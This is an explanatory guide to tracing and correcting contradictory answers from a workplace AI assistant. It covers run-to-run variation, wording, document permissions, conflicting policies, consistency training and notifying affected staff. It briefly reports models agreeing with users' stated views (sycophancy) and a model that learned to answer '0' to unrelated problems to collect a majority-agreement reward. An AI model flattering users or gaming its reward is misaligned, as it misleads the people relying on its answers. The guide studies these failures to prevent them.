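An auditor who has reproduced the conflict about leave knows that the assistant gives both answers, but still has to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. Withdrawing an old handbook won't help if the answers differ by chance, nor will new instructions if half of the managers can't open the current policy.

### Causes and the traces they leave

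The log often narrows the possibilities before anyone runs a test.

| Cause | Trace in the log | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | Identical inputs, different answers | Repeat the same input |
| Wording | Same facts, different phrasing, often different passages | Swap the wording |
| Identity cue | Answers split by role, tone or dialect | Remove or swap the cue |
| User's stated view | The answer matches what the user expected | Remove the view, then reverse it |
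| Memory | Only one user's input included saved details | Turn memory off |
| Permissions | One search returned a file that the other user can't open | Swap the permissions |
| Contradictory documents | The two answers cite passages that disagree | Supply each document alone |
| New model or instructions | Answers split by date | Rerun the earlier version |

Causes can combine. An old handbook page may contradict the current policy, for example, but come up only for certain accounts or certain wordings.

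The content of a wrong answer can indicate its cause. *AusClinBench* (2026) tested ten models on current Australian clinical policy and could classify 153 of the wrong answers they gave without the policy text. Of these, 66% stated a superseded Australian rule, 22% stated another country's rule, and 12% stated a value that no rule contains. These proportions may differ for an assistant that searches documents, but an auditor can quickly compare a wrong answer with last year's policy and then with other countries' policies.

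### Why temperature zero does not remove chance

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The same input often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest score and so should give the same answer each time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the same question can produce different scores for the possible next tokens. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which it adds numbers. Two managers who send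 the same question at different moments can therefore get slightly different scores, and when two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is selected.

Thinking Machines asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but if a model rated "carries over" and "lapses" almost equally likely, users could get contradictory advice.

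When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a test with a smaller model, this software increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output could slow a whole batch and cut the server's throughput by 56%. A newer method, *CoRun* (2026), had 15% to 324% higher throughput than the earlier approach. An organization can use such methods only if it runs the model itself or its supplier offers them.

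Repeatable output would also leave some conflicts in place, because managers rarely type exactly the same question, and a model that is almost evenly split between yes and no may change its answer with the wording. An auditor who repeated a single wording 20 times would get 20 identical answers and might miss the conflict. Repeatability is more useful for tracing causes, because it rules out chance as the reason an answer changed.

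### Wording and the user's stated view

In *AusClinBench*, two identical runs of one model agreed on 276 of 284 answers (97.2%). When the researchers reworded questions, the ten models' answers were consistent only 67% to 93% of the time. This is only weak evidence that rewording changes answers more than random variation between runs does, because the rewording test had 15 questions and the two results cover different sets of models.

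A question's wording can affect both the document search and the model. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* separates these effects by asking Llama 3.1 8B each question in five wordings. Across six sets of questions, the documents retrieved for two wordings overlapped by 27% to 52% on average, and the answers' agreement scores ranged from 48 to 78 out of 100. When the researchers gave the model the same documents for every wording, the scores rose to between 68 and 89, so the search caused part of the disagreement and the model caused the rest. An auditor can run the same check by giving the model the logistics manager's question with the passages retrieved for the sales manager's question.

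Models also tend to agree with views the user has stated, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o after users complained that it was too sycophantic.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, measured the effect of unsupported hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Two small models chose the suggested answer more than half the time on questions they had answered wrongly without a hint, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. To test for this in the leave case, the auditor can ask the question with "I assume it lapses", with "I assume it carries over" and with neither. If the answer changes to match the assumption, the managers' expectations are at least part of the cause.

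### Replaying the two managers' questions

A replay runs a logged or reconstructed question again with one thing changed. It should run in a copy of the assistant that cannot send messages or approve requests. If the replay uses a real conversation, the restricted system can run it and release only the number of yes and no answers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Rebuild both managers' inputs, including earlier turns, permissions, documents, memory, instructions, model and mode.
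2. Run each input 20 times, in a new conversation each time, to confirm that the answers still differ.
3. Take the logistics manager's input, replace one factor with the sales manager's version, and run it 20 times. Restore that factor before changing the next.
4. Do the same in the other direction, starting from the sales manager's input.
5. Repeat the change that made the difference, using fresh runs.

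Suppose the replay produces these results:

| Input | "Yes" answers in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Sales manager's (A) | 19 |
| Logistics manager's (B) | 2 |
| B with A's wording | 4 |
| B with A's memory | 2 |
| B with A's model and mode | 3 |
| B with A's document permissions | 18 |
| A with B's document permissions | 3 |

Document permissions are clearly the main cause, since swapping them changes the answer in both directions. The rise from two to four with the sales manager's wording could easily be due to chance. A result would have to reach 9 out of 20 to differ significantly from 2 out of 20 at the usual 5% level. The last step matters because an auditor who tests many factors will sometimes get a significant result by chance.

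At these rates, the two managers would get opposite answers 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10). With the same permissions, they would still get opposite answers 14% of the time (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90). Correcting the permissions would remove most of the conflict but leave some run-to-run variation.

The auditor now knows which factor matters, but still has to find the document responsible. In this case, the search from the sales account returns this year's policy, which is in a folder the logistics account can't open. The search from the logistics account returns last year's handbook instead.

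Sometimes no single swap changes the answer because two causes work together. The auditor can then swap half of the factors at once and, if the answer changes, keep dividing that half. If neither half changes the answer alone, the combination includes a factor from each.

### What cannot be replayed

A supplier may hide its own instructions to the model, the rules that rank search results, the exact passages retrieved or the text drawn from memory. An automatic mode may send the same question to different models. The supplier may also have changed or retired the model since the original conversation.

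Blair-Stanek and Van Durme faced this problem when they looked for the cause of unstable legal answers at temperature zero. They suggested several possible causes, including the order in which numbers are added, differences in server hardware and the way a supplier divides work among processors, but could not test these because the models were proprietary. They also warned that changes by the suppliers might prevent others from reproducing their results.

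Suppose the rebuilt logistics question now gets a yes in 19 of 20 runs. The supplier may have updated the model, someone may have corrected a document, or the original answer may have been a rare one. The auditor should record the cause as unknown and list the parts of the input that nobody could restore. The organization still has to help the people who received the wrong advice.

Regular tests can make up for some of the missing information. If the company asks the same planted questions every week and keeps the answers, it can tell roughly when the assistant's advice changed and ask the supplier what happened that week. When it renews the contract, it can also require the supplier to give notice of model changes and access to retrieved passages.

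### Tracing contradictions between documents

When the organization's documents disagree, someone has to find the passages that conflict. González and Díaz, of the software company Mentomy, propose a framework for this in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026). It checks the documents, the passages retrieved for a question, and the answer.

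At the document level, a model extracts each fact as an entity, an attribute and a value, and records which document it came from. Software then groups facts that have the same entity and attribute. Here is how that might work for leave:

| Entity | Attribute | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee on probation | Leave carried over | Five days | This year's policy |
| Employee on probation | Leave carried over | None | Last year's handbook |

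Different values for the same entity-attribute pair count as a conflict when they come from different documents, and the index identifies both sources. The consistency score is the share of pairs without a conflict. In one test collection, the software flagged 58 of 882 pairs, for a score of 0.93.

At the answer level, a model checks whether the retrieved passages support the answer and whether any of them contradict it. This can reveal a problem even when the answer is right. In one test, the assistant gave the correct speed of light, 299,792 km/s, but one of its passages gave 250,000 km/s, so the answer scored 0.41 out of 1 for consistency. Another user whose permissions excluded the correct passage might have received the wrong figure. Before the model answers, Mentomy's system, for example, removes passages the user isn't allowed to open.

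González and Díaz also found that relevance scores do not reveal contradictions. Of the four collections they tested, the one with deliberately altered facts had the highest average relevance score and the lowest average answer consistency. Two passages about leave during probation can both be highly relevant and still contradict each other.

González and Díaz ran a small evaluation on their employer's platform, using 25 questions and four artificial collections of 5 to 20 documents. One person compared the answers with the reference answers. The model extracted 34 of 40 selected facts, and 24 of 27 selected records matched their altered counterparts. The study does not establish how often the framework raises false alarms. The clean collection produced no flags, but its five documents each covered a different subject, so they were unlikely to contradict each other.

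Company policies would probably cause more false alarms. In the table above, both values could be correct for their own years. The index would need to include dates, countries and other relevant facts to tell a contradiction from a justified difference. It could also miss a real conflict if one document uses "probation" and another uses "trial period". A person should therefore read both sources before changing either.

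### Matching the correction to the cause

To correct the leave conflict, the personnel office should put this year's policy where every manager's account can open it. Last year's handbook may still govern some older cases, so the office should label it with the dates it covers or move it to an archive that the assistant searches only for those cases. If the current policy is in a restricted folder because it contains confidential material, the office can publish the leave rules separately.

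Someone must then check that the assistant's search has picked up the change. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes an invented support team whose assistant keeps quoting the previous day's shipping policy after an update. The departing shift leader has to warn the next one not to approve the assistant's draft.

For questions that come up often, the company can write an approved answer for the assistant to use. Shahid and colleagues give another invented example, in which an employee asks whether parental leave covers adoption, which the policy doesn't settle. The assistant asks the personnel team to choose between "same", "different" and "case by case", then stores the reply for the next employee who asks. This takes the personnel officer 30 seconds, which is convenient but too quick for a decision that will apply to everyone. An approved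 answer should have a named owner, a source, an expiry date and a list of the material facts it depends on. Without that list, the assistant might give the answer for Country A to a manager in Country B.

If the managers got different answers because one of them left out a fact, the assistant's instructions should require it to ask for missing facts. For the leave question, it would need the employee's country, contract type, probation status and leave year before giving a definite answer. If identity cues change what the assistant advises, the instructions can require it to give everyone the same core facts, although the "factual floor" on smoking had uneven effects across models.

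Some conflicts remain even when the documents are clear, the facts are complete and no single factor changes the answer. If specialists find both answers reasonable, as the legal expert did in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, the question probably calls for judgment. The assistant should then explain the considerations and refer the user to a named person or office. Those people should record their decisions and consult earlier ones so that their own answers don't conflict.

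The company should use version control to manage changes to the model and its instructions. Where the supplier allows it, the company should keep the assistant on a dated version of the model and run its planted questions on the next version before switching. Staying on one version only postpones the problem, because suppliers eventually retire models. If new instructions cause conflicts, the company can restore an earlier version of them. If a quick mode causes conflicts on sensitive subjects, the company can disable that mode or send those subjects to a single model.

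After any correction, the auditor should repeat the original test from both accounts and with several wordings. The auditor needs about 60 runs to have a 95% chance of catching an error that still occurs 5% of the time, so twenty correct answers are not enough to show that the fault is rare.

### Making reworded questions agree

Researchers have also tried to make assistants less sensitive to wording in general. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards*, from Capital One and the University of Maryland, describes Con-RAG, a training method. The model answers six wordings of a question four times each, and the training rewards each answer for resembling the answers to the other wordings. For questions with short factual answers, the training also rewards correctness. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

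| Question set | Agreement score, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answers | 77.8 → 91.3 | 56% → 77% |
| HotpotQA, several facts | 62.5 → 73.6 | 37% → 45% |
| 2Wiki, several facts | 65.5 → 77.8 | 28% → 39% |
| MuSiQue, several facts | 48.2 → 72.3 | 8% → 23% |
| ELI5, long explanations | 62.8 → 72.7 | 74% → 78% |
| Natural Questions, long answers | 53.2 → 59.3 | 61% → 59% |

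Agreement improved on all six sets, and accuracy fell slightly on only one. Gains were smaller on the last two sets, which are closest to staff questions because their answers are longer and the training used no reference answers. The model searched Wikipedia rather than company policies. An organization can use this method only if it can train its own model.

A second approach leaves the model unchanged. In *CQC-RAG* (Sun, Liu and Shao, 2026), one model rewrites a question in four other ways, and the system ranks the same set of documents separately for each wording. For each wording, the answering model must find a supporting passage before it answers. Another model then scores every answer and its passage against all five wordings, and the system chooses the answer whose scores are high and vary little. Each question therefore requires five answers and 25 checks instead of a single answer.

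With this method, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 49.2% to 59.7% on TriviaQA and from 12.3% to 32.6% on MuSiQue. The comparison across wordings contributed little to this gain, since removing it lowered the share by only 0.8 percentage points on TriviaQA and 1.5 on MuSiQue. Removing the requirement to find a supporting passage first lowered it by 15.9 and 8.6 points. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether users who word a question differently would get the same answer. Requiring evidence first is probably the better place for a company to start, because it improved accuracy more and is much cheaper.

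Consistency training teaches a model to answer a question containing a hint as it would answer the same question without one, which can make the model less likely to adopt the user's view. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used two versions on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both made the model less susceptible to irrelevant cues.

The training may also make a model ignore correct hints. Gupta and colleagues compared four versions of it on two small models and found that correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Most of the protection also depended on the hint's position. The hint came before the question during training, and when it came at the end instead, two of the versions removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect.

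A manager who writes "a colleague in sales was told five days" may be repeating correct advice. The assistant should check the claim against the policy instead of ignoring it or adopting it automatically. Gupta and colleagues did not test whether the training also makes models ignore material facts, so a company that uses such training should include planted pairs in which a changed fact ought to change the answer.

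### The danger of one wrong answer for everyone

Suppose the assistant correctly tells 30 of 40 managers that leave carries over and tells the other ten that it lapses. If the company mistakenly adopts "lapses" as the approved answer, all 40 will get wrong advice. The conflict rate will fall to zero, and comparing logged answers will no longer reveal the error.

Training can produce the same result if it rewards only agreement. In one example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model received a reward whenever its answer matched the majority of its own attempts. It learned to answer "0" to unrelated science problems about a sugar solution and a spinning wheel. It received full reward both times, even though its reasoning contained the correct results. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the same pattern over longer training, with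 agreement rising sharply as accuracy collapsed.

Encouraging a model to try more varied answers does not necessarily help. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouragement applied equally to all answers can keep the correct answer among the model's attempts but cannot overturn a wrong majority. Pres and colleagues, who advocate training for consistency, therefore pair it with a separate objective based on correct answers or other outside rewards. Con-RAG's results support this pairing. With a smaller model on TriviaQA, training for agreement alone gave 51.5% accuracy, while training for both agreement and correctness gave 60.0% and slightly better agreement.

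Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness on difficult questions. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), consistent behavior generally went with correct results. But among the hardest tasks, 52 of the 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently were marked wrong, and roughly 70% of those were genuine errors. The researchers defined hard tasks as those that models usually got wrong, so a high error rate is unsurprising, but the models' consistency did not indicate this. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found a similar pattern when systems labeled legal documents. Jev, the system that most often repeated the same answer, had the lowest accuracy on the answers it repeated. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* calls such repeated errors "reliable incorrectness".

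The main safeguard is to decide what is correct before making the answers agree. A specialist should work from the policy or law that governs the case, without knowing which answer the assistant gave more often. For a serious matter, a second specialist should check the result independently. As a further check, the organization can plant questions that call for different answers.

The company also has to check answers that agree. Each quarter, reviewers could pick 100 groups of similar cases at random from those without a conflict and compare each group's shared answer with the policy. If they found no errors, the share of all conflict-free groups with a wrong answer would probably be below 3%. Staff also need an easy way to challenge an approved answer, because the person who knows about an exception may be the manager dealing with it.

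### Deciding what to fix first

A large log may contain more conflicts than the company can investigate at once. The company should rank them first by the severity of the possible harm, then by how soon the harm could occur and whether anyone could undo it, and then by the number of people affected. If it simply multiplied severity by the number of people, 300 contradictory answers about parking could rank ahead of two about a drug dose.

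If a conflict is serious, the company can immediately stop the assistant from answering that question and refer users to a specialist, without waiting for a replay. The leave conflict is less dangerous, but if the auditor finds it in mid-December, the personnel office has only two weeks before managers start treating unused leave as lost.

### Whom to tell

The company should search the log for everyone who received the wrong answer, not just the two managers whose conversations revealed the conflict. In a third invented example from Shahid and colleagues, the founder of a small software company investigates one disputed refund and finds that the assistant quoted the same wrong policy in seven other tickets.

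The restricted system can then send these users a correction that states what was wrong, what is right and what they should do:

"On December 11, the assistant told you that unused leave lapses during probation. Employees on probation in Country A can carry over up to five days with your approval. Please reconsider any request you refused, and contact the personnel office by January 15 if you need help."

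The message should tell the manager that they did nothing wrong by following the advice. Managers who forwarded the answer will need to pass the correction on to the people they sent it to. If some conversations are missing from the log, the company should also publish a general notice.

The people the advice was about also have to be told, and the personnel office should contact them directly if it can identify them from leave records. It should also tell the owner of the faulty document, the team that runs the assistant and, if the product caused the fault, the supplier. In a hospital, the clinician responsible for the patient and the patient safety team should hear first.

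### Revisiting decisions

For each conflict, the personnel office should decide how far back to look, which past decisions to reopen and who can approve an exception for a missed deadline. The leave records may show refusals that the log doesn't, since some managers could have learned the wrong rule from a colleague rather than the assistant.

Mistakes in an employee's favor are harder to handle. If the correct rule had been that leave lapses, the sales employee might already have booked a holiday with the extra days. The company could let such decisions stand when people relied on the advice in good faith, unless the law or someone's safety requires otherwise. Whatever it chooses, it should apply the same rule to everyone in that position, or the correction will create a new inconsistency.

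Carrying over leave requires the manager's approval, so the company shouldn't automatically restore five days to every employee on probation. The logistics manager should reconsider the refusal under the correct rule, as if the employee had asked in December. If the manager approves, payroll should restore the days even though the year has ended, and the personnel office should check that they appear in the employee's balance before closing the case.
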